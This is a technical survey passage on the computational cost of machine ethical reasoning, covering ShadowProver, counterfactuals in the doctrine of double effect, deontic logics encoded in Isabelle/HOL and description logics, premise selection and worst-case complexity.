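These are upper limits, and a prover that works backwards from the goal may stay far below them. If the goal is that spraying d for p is forbidden, the prover sets z to d and x to p, then looks for someone on p's ward who is allergic to d, which takes at most n attempts. It may succeed on the first attempt, but if nobody there is allergic to d, it has to rule out every patient before it stops. A lucky search order therefore saves less time when the search fails. This matters for the doctrine of double effect because two of its conditions (that the action is not forbidden and that the agent intends no harm) hold only when a search fails.

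ShadowProver also does some reasoning regardless of the goal. Between calls to its first-order prover, it reasons forward from every agent's beliefs, including those of agents that do not appear in the goal. In the small calculus that Govindarajulu and colleagues use to present the algorithm, beliefs also persist, so the prover may combine beliefs held at two moments and infer their joint consequence at any moment from the later one onwards. In a scenario that runs from moment 0 to moment 5, two beliefs held at moment 0 can produce six copies of the same conclusion, one for each moment.

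Larger scenarios add questions as well as premises. To show that no harm is a means to a good, the checker must answer one question for each combination of a harm, a good and a pair of moments in which the harm comes first. Moments 1 to 6 contain 15 such pairs, so a scenario with one harm and two goods requires 30 questions, and one with ten harms and ten goods requires 1,500.

### Why the number of premises is a poor guide

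Several properties of a premise set affect running time more than its size does. The two trolley problems differ by a single formula, but the test for harmful means took about nine times as long in one as in the other.

Quantifiers probably affect the growth in running time most. A thousand plain facts of the form Allergic(p, d) cannot combine with one another, but the rule that every order has an earlier order authorising it makes a prover run for ever from a single starting fact.

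A single premise can also turn into many clauses. Suppose an emergency override applies only if A₁ and B₁ hold, or A₂ and B₂ hold, and so on for ten pairs. The simplest conversion makes a separate clause for every way of choosing one statement from each pair, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, clauses. In his paper in *Practical Aspects of Automated Reasoning*, edited by Konev, Schmidt and Schulz (2010), Lawrence Paulson reports that real problems triggered this exponential growth in Sledgehammer, the tool that passes Isabelle users' problems to automatic provers. The developers had to impose an arbitrary cut-off of 60 clauses. Better conversions avoid the exponential growth by naming parts of the formula. Paulson also found that labelling every term with its type can take quadratic space, which makes the formulas longer without increasing their number.

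Equality increases the number of ways to write the same formula. If a patient has two names and a formula mentions the patient three times, there are eight ways to write it. Provers reduce the number of versions by consistently replacing one name with the other, but they first have to prove that the names are equal.

Nesting operators multiplies the contexts in which a prover can reason. Three agents have three sets of beliefs, nine sets of beliefs about beliefs, and 27 sets at the next level. According to *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, some versions of the calculus limit how deeply the operators may nest.

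Running time also depends on proof length. As a rough model, if a prover has ten possible inferences at each step, there are 1,000 sequences of three steps and 10 billion sequences of ten. One relevant premise that lengthens the proof can therefore add more running time than many irrelevant ones. Adding a premise can also save time. If Γ already contains the statement that p must not receive d, the prover can finish without using the general rule.

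Finally, the result depends on the prover, so a growth curve for one may not hold for another. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) lists results for several first-order provers on the same theorems. For a group of 19 theorems, the figures for the prover E lie between 0.54 and 0.66, while those for Vampire lie between 60 and 318, presumably in seconds. But in tests by Böhme and Nipkow that Paulson cites, Vampire was the best of three provers on problems from Isabelle, although running all three for five seconds solved as many problems as running Vampire alone for two minutes.

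### The counterfactual condition

The clearest case of exponential growth comes from the fifth condition of the doctrine of double effect, which the 2017 trolley work left out. This condition requires an agent that causes harm to wish that the situation had not called for it. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, by the same researchers, divides the condition in two. The agent must want to be in a different situation where some permitted action has no bad effects. It must also believe that it would not perform the harmful action in such a situation.

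The second half is a counterfactual, which the material conditional φ → ψ cannot express because it is true whenever φ is false. If Γ proves that John did not go to the doctor, it also proves both "if John went to the doctor, John is well" and "if John went to the doctor, John is dead." To reason about what would have happened, a prover has to set aside some of the premises in Γ.

The paper writes the counterfactual as φ ↪ ψ and defines it by a search for premises worth keeping. It follows from Γ if φ contradicts itself, or if there is a subset Γ′ of Γ that meets two requirements:

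- Γ′ is consistent with the supposition φ.
- Γ′ and φ together prove the consequence ψ.

The paper's simplest problem has two premises, that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. The counterfactual is that if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human. Two premises have four subsets:

| Premises kept | Consistent with "Socrates is not mortal"? | Prove "Socrates is not human"? |
|---|---|---|
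| Both | No | Yes, as a contradiction proves anything |
| All humans are mortal | Yes | Yes |
| Socrates is human | Yes | No |
| Neither | Yes | No |

The second row meets both requirements, so the counterfactual holds.

Each added premise doubles the number of subsets, since every subset can include it or leave it out. With n premises there are 2ⁿ subsets, and in the worst case the search must check all of them. That is 32,768 subsets for 15 premises and about 550 billion for 39, the size of the premise set in the trolley problem with the switch. At one millisecond per subset, the first search would take 33 seconds and the second about 17 years.

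The paper describes two orders for the search. One starts with small subsets. Once the program proves the consequence from a subset, it can skip the proofs for every larger set containing that subset, because the consequence follows from those too. The other starts with large subsets. Once the program finds one that is consistent with the supposition, it can skip the consistency tests for all of its subsets, which must also be consistent. The paper recommends starting with large subsets for first-order logic and more expressive logics, because a consistency test in these logics may never end.

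Starting with large subsets also works well when only a few premises conflict with the supposition. If dropping one premise out of 39 is enough, the search needs at most 40 subsets: the full set and the 39 that lack one premise. If two must be dropped, it needs at most 781, and if three must be dropped, 9,920. The number of premises that must be dropped can therefore matter much more than the total number.

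Both shortcuts assume, as the paper states, that adding a premise never removes a conclusion, a property called monotonicity. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note in their trolley paper that provability there is not monotonic, because it includes the event calculus. In such a calculus, a prover may conclude that the trolley stays on track 1 because nothing in Γ diverts it, and a new premise about the switch would remove that conclusion. For such premise sets, skipping tests could give a wrong answer.

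The consistency test is an approximation. The program runs a prover to search for a contradiction and, if it finds none within a time limit δ, treats the subset as consistent. Checking a consistent subset can therefore take the full time limit. With δ set to one second, testing all 32,768 subsets of 15 premises could take more than nine hours. A shorter limit saves time but makes the program more likely to accept an inconsistent subset. Since anything follows from an inconsistent subset, the ethical condition could then pass when it should fail.

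For a counterfactual inside a belief, the definition limits the search to premises with the same operator, agent and time, so the prover considers only subsets of the agent's beliefs at that time and ignores the rest of Γ. If ten of 39 premises are such beliefs, there are 1,024 subsets to consider, although beliefs that the prover derives as it runs can add to that number.

The definition is flawed because it allows contradictory conclusions. In the Socrates problem, the subset containing only "Socrates is human" is consistent with the supposition that he is not mortal, and it trivially proves that he is human. The definition therefore implies both that he would be human if he were not mortal and that he would not be human. An agent could likewise satisfy the fifth condition while believing that it would perform the harmful action in the better situation. One remedy is to require that every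 largest consistent subset prove the consequence. That rules out both conclusions about Socrates, including the intended one that he would not be human, unless general rules take priority over particular facts. This requirement would also increase the running time, because the search could no longer stop at the first subset that works.

### Timing counterfactuals on sixteen problems

The researchers tested their program on 16 problems, each with 2 to 15 premises. In each problem, the premises prove a supposition φ false. The researchers used φ to build a true counterfactual φ ↪ ψ, an ordinary conditional φ → ⊥ and an absurd counterfactual φ ↪ ⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction. The ordinary conditional holds in every problem because φ is false. The absurd counterfactual should always fail because φ and premises consistent with it cannot prove a contradiction.

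| Formula | Mean (s) | Fastest (s) | Slowest (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True counterfactual, φ ↪ ψ | 2.496 | 0.449 | 11.14 |
| Ordinary conditional, φ → ⊥ | 0.169 | 0.089 | 0.341 |
| Absurd counterfactual, φ ↪ ⊥ | 19.7 | 1.93 | 120.67 |

On average, a true counterfactual took about 15 times as long as the ordinary conditional, and even the fastest true counterfactual took longer than the slowest ordinary conditional. The absurd counterfactuals took about eight times as long as the true ones, mainly because of timeouts.

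These figures are ranges and do not show how running time grows, because the paper does not match the times to the numbers of premises. The problem that took 11.14 seconds may not be the one with 15 premises. The paper also does not state the hardware or the value of δ. The program clearly did not test every subset of the largest problem at the speed of an ordinary proof, since 32,768 subsets at 0.089 seconds each would take about 49 minutes and the slowest run took about two. Either the shortcuts removed most of the work or a time limit ended the search, and the maximum of 120.67 seconds looks very much like a two-minute limit.

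The absurd counterfactuals are unusual in form, and the researchers regard them as a sanity check and do not expect them to be common in practice. But an ethical gate will often face a condition that does not hold. No subset will then meet both requirements, so the search cannot end early. For such cases, the third row is probably a better guide than the first.

Checking the ethical condition itself on the trolley dilemmas took about 9.2 seconds. The first half, the wish for a different situation, took about 0.78 seconds, and the second half, the counterfactual belief, took about 8.378 seconds. The premises included axioms about situations, as well as common knowledge that agents perform only permitted actions and, outside dilemmas, choose actions with only good effects. Checking the condition took more than twice as long as simulating and checking both trolley problems without it, although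 the two papers may have used different machines.

The researchers conclude that their model "can be computationally feasible". The results support this for true counterfactuals with up to 15 premises. The researchers call their search algorithm "quite simple" and suggest adding heuristics, written by hand or learned. A heuristic that guesses which premises to drop could help greatly with true counterfactuals, but it would help less with false ones, because a failed guess does not rule out the remaining subsets.

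### Measurements from ethical checks

The self-sacrifice version of the doctrine would be a good test of how running time grows. To show that only the agent will be harmed, a prover has to rule out harm to everyone else in the scenario, so each bystander adds at least one more thing to prove about what the agent knows. The formal version leaves out the counterfactual condition, so the prover doesn't have to search over subsets.

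The self-sacrifice conditions also require the agent to know that the one who will be harmed is itself. A robot could know that unit 7 will be destroyed without knowing that it is unit 7. Philosophers call beliefs about oneself as oneself *de se* beliefs, and Govindarajulu and colleagues list them among the requirements for the logic. The small calculus for which they give their proof algorithm meets their other requirements but not this one. Their paper reports no running times for checking the self-sacrifice conditions.

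There are also very few direct measurements of how running time changes with the number of premises for other ethical checks. The trolley problems have almost the same number of formulas, so they offer little basis for comparison. Bringsjord and colleagues timed two decisions about locking a gun but did not say how many premises each used. In the hospital scenario, Furbach and colleagues timed a single satisfiability test in two reasoners, whose times differed by only 0.048 seconds, and left wider comparisons to future work.

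These results cannot be combined to show how running time grows with the number of premises, because the tests differ in logic, prover, question and probably hardware. The hospital test took about 2.5 seconds with roughly a dozen formulas, while the slower of the two tests for harmful means took 0.49 seconds with 39. Any of those differences could explain why the test with more formulas was faster.

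None of these papers tests the same ethical question on the same prover as premises are added. A simple experiment would be to ask whether p may receive d in a hospital with 10, 20, 40 and 80 patients, keeping the machine and time limit fixed. Running it once with irrelevant patients and again with rules that lengthen the proof would show how each affects running time. The experiment should also include questions whose answer is no, since search time may grow fastest for those.

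### Isabelle and the number of sentences

The closest measurements come from a task with no particular ethical content. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that checks whether a written explanation supports its conclusion. The program works much like Farjami and colleagues' system for bioethical arguments, so their running times probably depend on similar things. It turns each explanatory sentence into an axiom, and a language model drafts the proof steps that Isabelle/HOL checks.

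The researchers used 300 examples from three datasets. Explanations have one sentence in e-SNLI, typically two in QASC, and between one and 16 in WorldTree. The researchers plotted Isabelle's average solving time against the number of explanatory sentences in the planned proof, and separately against the number of proof steps.

These plots are only indirect evidence about ethical premise sets. Isabelle sometimes got stuck on a step, so the researchers stopped it after 65 seconds, which hides how long the hardest searches would have taken. The averages also include files with syntax errors, where the time partly reflects faulty translation. Most importantly, each proof step names the axioms it relies on, so the automatic method does not have to search through all the sentences. The sentence count therefore measures the length of an argument more than the effect of irrelevant premises. A hospital's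 Γ could contain hundreds of irrelevant facts but need only a two-step proof.

Longer explanations were harder to verify. With GPT-4, 84 percent of explanations were valid after revision for e-SNLI, 55 percent for QASC and 37 percent for WorldTree. Translation accounts for part of the difficulty. The success rate of Llama2-70b, a weaker model, rose from 7 to 65 percent on e-SNLI when Quan and colleagues had GPT-4 do only the translation.

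Failed attempts add to the running time. The program can try the original explanation and ten revisions. If Isabelle used its full 65 seconds on each of the 11 proofs, the checks would take almost 12 minutes, not counting the language model's time. Revision can also enlarge the premise set. One example begins with a woman looking through a photo album and concludes that there is a lady with a book. The first explanation, with one sentence, and the second, with two, both fail, and the third succeeds with three. Supplying too few premises may therefore add running time through repeated attempts, although supplying too many also slows the proof search.

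### Choosing premises before the search

Premise selection tries to keep the necessary premises and remove the rest before the prover starts. Sledgehammer's developers first gave the provers two libraries, each with hundreds of proven facts. According to Paulson, the provers could then solve only trivial problems, and a simple premise filter greatly improved their success. The developers later extended the filter to Isabelle's full collection of about 7,000 theorems.

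The filter that Paulson described in 2010 works by comparing symbols:

1. It scores each available fact by how many names it shares with the goal. Rare names count for more than common ones.
2. It accepts the facts with high scores.
3. It scores the remaining facts again, this time also counting names they share with the facts it has just accepted.
4. It repeats this with a decay factor that makes later rounds count for less, so that the process ends.

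In the hospital, the goal Forbidden(give(d, p)) shares two rare names, d and p, with the fact that p is allergic to d, and it shares "Forbidden" and "give" with the general rule. It shares nothing with the fact that another patient is allergic to another drug. Once the filter accepts the rule, that fact scores slightly higher because both contain "Allergic", but the word is so common that it should add almost nothing. A good filter would select a handful of premises whether the hospital had ten patients or a thousand. The filter still has to score every fact, but that work grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, whereas the number of pairs they can form grows with its square.

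Filtering premises could save much more time for counterfactuals. Cutting 39 premises to ten reduces the number of subsets from about 550 billion to 1,024. Under the paper's definition, filtering can make the prover miss a counterfactual that holds, but it cannot by itself make a false one pass, because any subset of the selected premises is also a subset of Γ.

Symbol matching works poorly when a goal contains only common names, because hundreds of facts look equally relevant. It can also discard a fact that a proof needs. Suppose the goal is that giving Augmentin to p is forbidden. Γ contains four relevant premises: Augmentin contains amoxicillin, amoxicillin is a penicillin, p is allergic to penicillins, and nobody may receive a drug containing something they are allergic to. The second premise mentions neither Augmentin nor p. The filter can select it only in a later round, through names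 it shares with premises already accepted, and by then the decay factor may have pushed its score below the threshold. Without it, the prover cannot show that the drug is forbidden.

In a monotonic logic, any proof from the selected premises is also a proof from the full set, so a positive answer remains valid. A failed search is inconclusive, because the missing premise might have completed the proof. A gate that permits whatever the prover cannot show to be forbidden would give p the Augmentin. The doctrine's two conditions that require the absence of a proof have the same weakness. A cautious system would repeat a failed search on the full set, but this loses the time saved by selection in the cases likely to take longest.

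With the event calculus, even a positive answer may be wrong. If the filter drops the formula that represents someone throwing the switch, the prover can conclude that the trolley stays on track 1 and kills two people, which does not follow from the full set of premises. A filter for such a system would have to keep every event that could affect the outcome, even if it shares few or no names with the goal.

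Selecting premises can also hide contradictions. Sledgehammer's translation into first-order logic left out most type information, which made the translated library inconsistent. MaLARea, a system that learns from its own successful proofs, found the inconsistency and used it to "prove" the entire test suite. In Paulson's view, Sledgehammer worked only because its filter usually chose too few facts to produce a contradiction. Similarly, if two of a hospital's rules about visiting hours conflict, leaving those rules out keeps the contradiction from affecting a verdict about p's medication, but nobody learns of the conflict until a question about visitors brings both rules into the same proof.

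After a prover finds a proof, a program can reduce the premises further. One tool for Sledgehammer reruns the same prover on smaller sets of the facts used in the proof until it finds a minimal set. This takes more time, so it would not help with an urgent first decision, but it gives a person fewer premises to inspect and makes the proof easier to reconstruct. Other systems avoid much of the selection problem by generating only the rules that currently apply, or by using restricted rule languages in which reasoning takes linear time.

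## Translating ethical rules for general-purpose provers

ShadowProver's developers had to write it specially for one family of logics. Designers can avoid writing their own prover by translating their ethical rules into a logic that already has good ones. *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) translates such rules into higher-order logic, which can express almost anything a designer is likely to need but is undecidable. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) translates them into a description logic, which can express far less, but a suitable prover for it will always finish with a yes or a no.

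Both translations use possible worlds, each of which is a complete way things could be. In standard deontic logic, R(w, v) means that world v is ideal from the standpoint of world w. An action is obligatory in w if it happens in every world that is ideal from w, and permitted if it happens in at least one. The axiom that whatever is obligatory is also permitted then means that every world has at least one ideal world.

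### Translating one obligation by hand

Higher-order logic lets quantifiers and functions range over predicates as well as individuals, so a designer can define a modal operator inside the logic. In LogiKEy, the framework of Benzmüller and colleagues, a formula becomes a predicate on worlds, true of exactly those worlds where the formula holds. The obligation operator becomes a function that turns one such predicate into another:

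Oφ = λw. ∀v (R(w, v) → φ(v))

Here λw means "the property of being a world w such that". The obligation not to give drug d to patient p is O¬Give(d, p). With a as the actual world, it translates like this:

1. Give(d, p) gains a place for the world, so Give(d, p, v) means that p receives d in v.
2. The negation becomes λv. ¬Give(d, p, v), which is true of every world where p does not receive d.
3. The definition of O turns this into λw. ∀v (R(w, v) → ¬Give(d, p, v)).
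4. Applying the result to a gives ∀v (R(a, v) → ¬Give(d, p, v)). In no world that is ideal from a does p receive d.

The last line no longer contains the operator and is an ordinary first-order formula. The allergy rule likewise becomes the clause ¬Allergic(x, y, w) ∨ ¬R(w, v) ∨ ¬Give(y, x, v). To prove the obligation by refutation, a prover assumes that some world b is ideal from a and that p receives d there. The three facts Allergic(p, d, a), R(a, b) and Give(d, p, b) then each remove one alternative from the clause. The proof takes three resolution steps, compared with two when "Forbidden" was a plain predicate.

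The extra step adds little computation. The requirement that every world has an ideal world is riskier, because it becomes the clause R(w, s(w)), where s(w) names an ideal world for w. Starting from a world a, a prover can use this clause to generate s(a), s(s(a)) and so on without end, as it could with the orders that each need an earlier order.

Defining an entire deontic logic in Isabelle/HOL takes about 30 lines. Users type obligations in the usual notation and Isabelle/HOL unfolds the definitions, so they do not have to look at the translation. Sledgehammer passes the problem to several automatic provers, and the model finder Nitpick looks for a finite set of worlds in which the premises hold and the goal fails.

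Designers still have to avoid the knife-owner contradiction. If "the owner of the knife" picks out the same person in every world, a prover can replace it with "Moe" even inside a belief. Designers have to let the owner vary from world to world, so that the agent's beliefs allow for worlds where somebody else owns the knife.

### Rules about broken rules

Standard deontic logic gets into trouble when somebody has already violated an obligation, as Chisholm's puzzle about Jones showed. Furbach and colleagues examine a version about theft. Person a ought not to steal, but a does steal. If a steals, the court ought to punish a, and if a does not steal, the court ought not to punish a. A designer can put the obligation operator around a whole conditional or only around its conclusion, and the choice changes what follows:

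| "If a steals, punish" | "If a does not steal, do not punish" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| steal → O punish | O(¬steal → ¬punish) | Contradictory |
| O(steal → punish) | O(¬steal → ¬punish) | Consistent, but the first rule already follows from the ban on stealing |
| steal → O punish | ¬steal → O¬punish | Consistent, but the second rule already follows from the fact that a steals |

The first row leads to a contradiction. Nobody steals in an ideal world, so by the second rule the court punishes nobody there. But a has stolen in the actual world, so by the first rule the court punishes a in every ideal world. At least one ideal world exists, and in it the court both punishes a and does not punish a.

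The encoding in the second row is consistent, but it wrongly implies that the court ought not to punish a, who is a thief. It also implies O(steal → reward), because any conditional that begins "if a steals" is true in a world without theft.

Furbach and colleagues prefer the encoding in the third row, which does imply that the court ought to punish *a*. Its ideal worlds are strange, though, because in all of them the court punishes *a*, who has stolen nothing.

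Standard deontic logic sorts worlds into ideal and not ideal, so it cannot describe the best response to a wrong. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2024) uses a family of logics that rank worlds from better to worse. These dyadic deontic logics have a conditional operator, O(ψ/φ), which means that ψ ought to hold given φ. It is true if ψ holds in all the best of the worlds where φ holds.

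Benzmüller and colleagues tried both approaches on an example about the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. A company ought to process personal data lawfully. If it has processed the data unlawfully, it ought to erase them. Under its agreement with the customer, it ought to keep lawfully processed data. The company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. In standard deontic logic, using the pattern in the first row, these premises contradict one another, so Isabelle proved that somebody ought to kill Mary, who does not appear in them.

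In a dyadic logic called system E, the rules are consistent. A ranking of three worlds satisfies all of them:

| Rank | How the company processed the data | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Lawfully | Kept them |
| Second | Unlawfully | Erased them |
| Worst | Unlawfully | Kept them |

The best world of all is lawful, and the best of the unlawful worlds is the one where the company erased the data. Let U(w) mean that the processing was unlawful in w, and w ⪰ y that w is at least as good as y. The duty to erase then translates as:

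∀w ((U(w) ∧ ∀y (U(y) → w ⪰ y)) → Erase(w))

Proof search is harder with this formula than with the one about the drug, because its condition contains a second quantifier. When a prover converts the formula to clauses, it has to introduce a function that maps each world that is not among the best to a rival, and it can then apply that function to the function's own outputs.

A machine that checks its decisions with system E has to put every relevant fact into the condition of its query, or it may get the wrong advice. In the best world the company keeps Peter's data, so the premises prove that, with no condition attached, the company ought not to erase them. That advice is wrong once the data have been processed unlawfully, so the condition has to include that fact. Further facts can change the answer again. If a court also needs the data as evidence, the best remaining worlds may be ones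 where the company keeps them. Benzmüller and colleagues asked about erasure in standard deontic logic, but their printed tests for system E cover only consistency and the killing of Mary.

### What Isabelle could prove, and how fast

In the GDPR example, Isabelle proved the contradiction in standard deontic logic "within a few milliseconds". In system E, Nitpick found a model of the rules and a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary. The provers also searched system E for a contradiction and found none before reaching the 20-second time limit the researchers had set.

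The few milliseconds are a poor guide to search time because Sledgehammer's external provers find a proof first, and Isabelle then replays it from the premises they used. The command that ran in milliseconds lists all seven of its premises, so they had been selected before it ran.

Lawniczak's master's thesis, *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning* (2025), applied LogiKEy to parts of the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. Standard deontic logic was enough for three of the prohibitions in Article 5. Four provers each proved that the Act requires prohibiting a system that uses subliminal techniques, causes physical harm and has the purpose of distorting behaviour. When Lawniczak left out the purpose, Nitpick produced a counterexample. An exception for police use of biometric identification also worked, but only because she wrote it into the rule. Every further exception would have to be written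 in too.

Article 16 has the same structure as the GDPR example. Providers must make high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements, and if a system falls short they must inform the authorities. Lawniczak added the unstated rule that a provider whose system conforms ought not to inform them. She encoded the rules in a dyadic logic by the philosophers Carmo and Jones, and Isabelle proved that the provider of a failing system ought to inform the authorities. Nitpick found counterexamples to the claims that the provider ought not to inform them and that the AI system ought to kill everyone. She then put the same rules into standard deontic logic, which took little more than importing a different file, and provers derived all three claims. The times printed beside the proofs in both articles range from 0 to 46 milliseconds, but these too are replay times.

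The Act also specifies who must do what, and when. To express this, Lawniczak encoded a temporal version of STIT ("seeing to it that") logic. Sledgehammer proved all but five of the logic's axioms and rules. Nitpick timed out on those five and found no model of the encoding. Lawniczak suspected that the logic has only infinite models, which Nitpick cannot find because it searches only finite sets. She was right, because every world has a later world, "later than" is transitive, and no world is later than itself, so any model must have infinitely many worlds. When she relaxed one constraint, Nitpick found a model with one world, but it also found counterexamples to four of the logic's own principles.

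She had more success after adding agents to the Carmo and Jones logic. The first version had a model and passed her tests on a rule about a broken duty. In a second version, which treated agents more generally, Nitpick found a model for an example from Article 31 but timed out on Article 16.

A study of property law includes one search time. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld, 2024) encodes an argument for each side of *Pierson v. Post* (1805). Post was hunting a fox when Pierson killed it and carried it off, and the court found for Pierson. Pierson's argument appeals to the legal certainty that comes with possession, and Post's to the public benefit of hunting foxes. Isabelle proved that each side's conclusion follows from its own premises. According to a comment in the file, the automatic proof for Post "needs approx. 20s", on unspecified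 hardware. Benzmüller and his colleagues nevertheless describe the tools as "very responsive", which is fair if the user is a lawyer trying out arguments.

The 2019 LogiKEy paper claims that "HOL's undecidability often does not hinder efficient experimentation". These studies support the claim well for small sets of rules. Designers found contradictions, avoided them by choosing a different logic, and got readable counterexamples when they left out a fact. The STIT failure does not count directly against the claim, because it happened when the model finder, Nitpick, could search only for finite models. Nitpick would have failed in the same way on a decidable logic with only infinite models.

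The evidence is weaker for harder ethical theories. The most ambitious case study formalizes Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. Isabelle verified the argument, and the provers exposed some minor faults in the original. But people wrote out the intermediate steps, and the provers only had to fill in the reasoning between them. A robot facing a new dilemma might not have anyone to write out those steps.

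Benzmüller and colleagues conclude from the GDPR example that a machine can reason about broken norms "at run-time". The example shows that the logic gives sensible answers to the questions they asked, but it does not establish the run-time claim, because it includes no search times and one of its tests ended only because it reached the time limit.

### Translating into a decidable logic

Description logics are languages for classifying things. A concept such as "patient" stands for a set of individuals, and a role such as "treats" stands for a relation between them. Furbach and colleagues use a description logic called ALC and let the individuals be worlds. Standard deontic logic then translates almost symbol by symbol:

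| Deontic logic | ALC | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Oφ | ∀r.φ | φ holds in every world that r leads to |
| Pφ | ∃r.φ | φ holds in at least one world that r leads to |
| Oφ → Pφ | ⊤ ⊑ ∃r.⊤ | r leads from every world to at least one world |

The obligation not to give d to p becomes ∀r.¬Give_d_p, which means the same as LogiKEy's ∀v (R(a, v) → ¬Give(d, p, v)), but ALC limits what else a designer can write. When worlds are the individuals, ALC has no variables left for patients and drugs, so Give_d_p has no internal structure. A general rule about allergies therefore needs a separate version for each patient and drug pair, or 5,000 rules for 100 patients and 50 drugs. In return, a decision procedure for ALC always ends with a correct answer, although it may take a very long time on some inputs.

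In the hospital scenario, which illustrates the method, four ethical codes called J, J*, O and O* give the two robots different duties. Here O names a code, not the obligation operator. The designers rate ending life support and delaying the medication as the worst outcome, and doing neither as the best.

| Code | First robot | Second robot | Outcomes the code allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Must end life support | No duty | Worst or second worst |
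| J* | Must end life support | Must delay medication | Worst |
| O | No duty | Must not delay medication | Second worst or best |
| O* | Must not end life support | Must not delay medication | Best |

The satisfiability test checks whether a code can be in force while some permitted world lacks the best outcome. This is impossible under O* because neither robot does harm in any permitted world, and by a rule that holds in all of these worlds, that is the best outcome.

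Under O, the same test has a solution. The second robot delivers the medication on time, but the first ends life support, which no rule of that code forbids. This world is a countermodel, and the designer can see from it which rule is missing.

Furbach and colleagues ran the O* test in two existing reasoners, Pellet and Hyper. Pellet works on ALC directly, while Hyper first requires another translation, into a special clause form whose size grows only moderately with the input. They also tried a version that places the outcome ratings among the general axioms, so that the ratings hold in every world, however many steps away. A third test detected the contradiction in the first encoding of the theft example.

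| Test | Pellet (s) | Hyper, proof only (s) | Hyper, with conversion to clauses (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 2.548 | 0.048 | 2.596 |
| Robots, ratings as general axioms | 2.468 | 0.048 | 2.102 |
| Theft | 2.31 | 0.03 | 1.749 |

The reasoners have similar total times for the robots, but the proof accounts for less than 2 percent of Hyper's total, and conversion accounts for the rest. The conversion time in the first row is exactly 2.548 seconds, the same as Pellet's whole run, which may be a coincidence or an error in the table. Conversion also takes up nearly all of Hyper's total in the other rows, but there it doesn't equal Pellet's time.

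Pellet also took nearly as long on the four short formulas about theft as on the dozen or so about robots. It probably spent most of that time starting up and loading the problem. Tests this small cannot show how either reasoner would perform on a hospital's full set of rules.

### What each translation gives up

The ALC translation has the same paradoxes as standard deontic logic. A prover using it can detect that a set of rules about broken duties is contradictory, but the translation cannot express the ranking that would resolve the contradiction. This limitation may not matter for a machine whose rules never mention violations. In the bioethics tests by Farjami and colleagues, standard deontic logic was part of the best-performing combination.

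A designer can also use a ranking of worlds and keep guaranteed termination. Benzmüller and colleagues cite a proof that system E is decidable as long as it has no quantifiers over things such as patients and drugs. They chose higher-order logic because they wanted those quantifiers, and because it lets them swap one deontic logic for another without writing a new prover. They also proved that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic, so the translation cannot cause a correct prover to return a wrong verdict, though the prover may still fail to return one.

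Searching for countermodels is also less dependable in higher-order logic. If Nitpick finds one, the designer knows that the conclusion does not follow from the rules. If it finds none, a larger or infinite countermodel may still exist. Parent and Benzmüller formalised Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", an argument that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, happy one. They found that, under one standard definition of "best", the assumptions behind the paradox contradict one another only if the number of possible worlds is finite. A designer would therefore be wrong to treat Nitpick's failure to find a finite model as proof of a contradiction.

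A designer at a desk can tolerate such gaps. If a search reaches the 20-second limit, the designer can rewrite a rule, drop some premises or try another prover. Fifty such failures take about 17 minutes. A robot that compares ten actions and reaches the limit on each one waits more than three minutes without getting any verdicts.

Running a model finder alongside the provers helps because a quick countermodel can end a search that would otherwise continue to the limit. Isabelle has a command that tries both, and Lawniczak used it on Article 16. Trying both would not have helped with her STIT encoding, where neither tool could settle the remaining questions. LogiKEy's method requires offline tests of response time before anyone installs an ethical reasoner in a machine. As of 2019, its use in cars, smart homes and social robots was still future work.

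For the description-logic route, the delay depends on how much the machine can prepare in advance. Two and a half seconds doesn't matter to someone comparing four codes before a hospital opens, but it is long for a robot deciding whether to move its arm. If the reasoner is already running and the code is already in clause form, the more relevant figure is the 0.048 seconds Hyper needed for the proof. The robot would still have to translate each new fact about its patients and add it to the clauses before the proof could start.

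## Worst-case complexity of ethical reasoning

An ethical check can be slow because its logic is hard to reason in, or because the ethical question itself requires a large search. A simpler logic helps only with the first problem. For example, if a principle permits only the best possible plan, a program has to check that no better plan exists, whichever logic it uses.

Complexity theory can measure both kinds of difficulty by how many steps, or how much memory, the hardest input of each size requires, and how fast that amount grows as inputs get larger. Because time is counted in steps instead of seconds, the results do not depend on the speed of a particular computer.

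### How hard each logic is

Theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains those in which every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Propositional satisfiability is an example, since the evidence is a list of truth values that makes all the formulas true.
- coNP contains those in which every "no" has such evidence. Whether a goal follows from Γ in propositional logic is an example, because one situation where the premises hold and the goal fails settles the matter.
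- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXPTIME contains those that a program can solve in exponential time.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and no other problem in the class is harder. No known method solves NP-complete, coNP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time on every input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. EXPTIME-complete problems provably take exponential time on some inputs.

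The table gives the worst-case complexity of deciding whether a goal follows from Γ. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) collects many of the results, and *On the Complexity of Input/Output Logic* (Sun and Robaldo) proves those for input/output logic.

| Logic | Worst case | What happens as Γ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic logic, restricted form | Linear time | Twice as many rules take about twice as many steps |
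| Propositional logic | coNP-complete | Each new statement of unknown truth can double the search |
| Input/output logic, most basic systems | coNP-complete | The same as for propositional logic |
| Input/output logic with constraints | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | The program searches through sets of rules, and each set needs propositional searches of its own |
| Basic modal logic (K) | PSPACE-complete | The program may have to visit exponentially many worlds, though it need not store them all at once |
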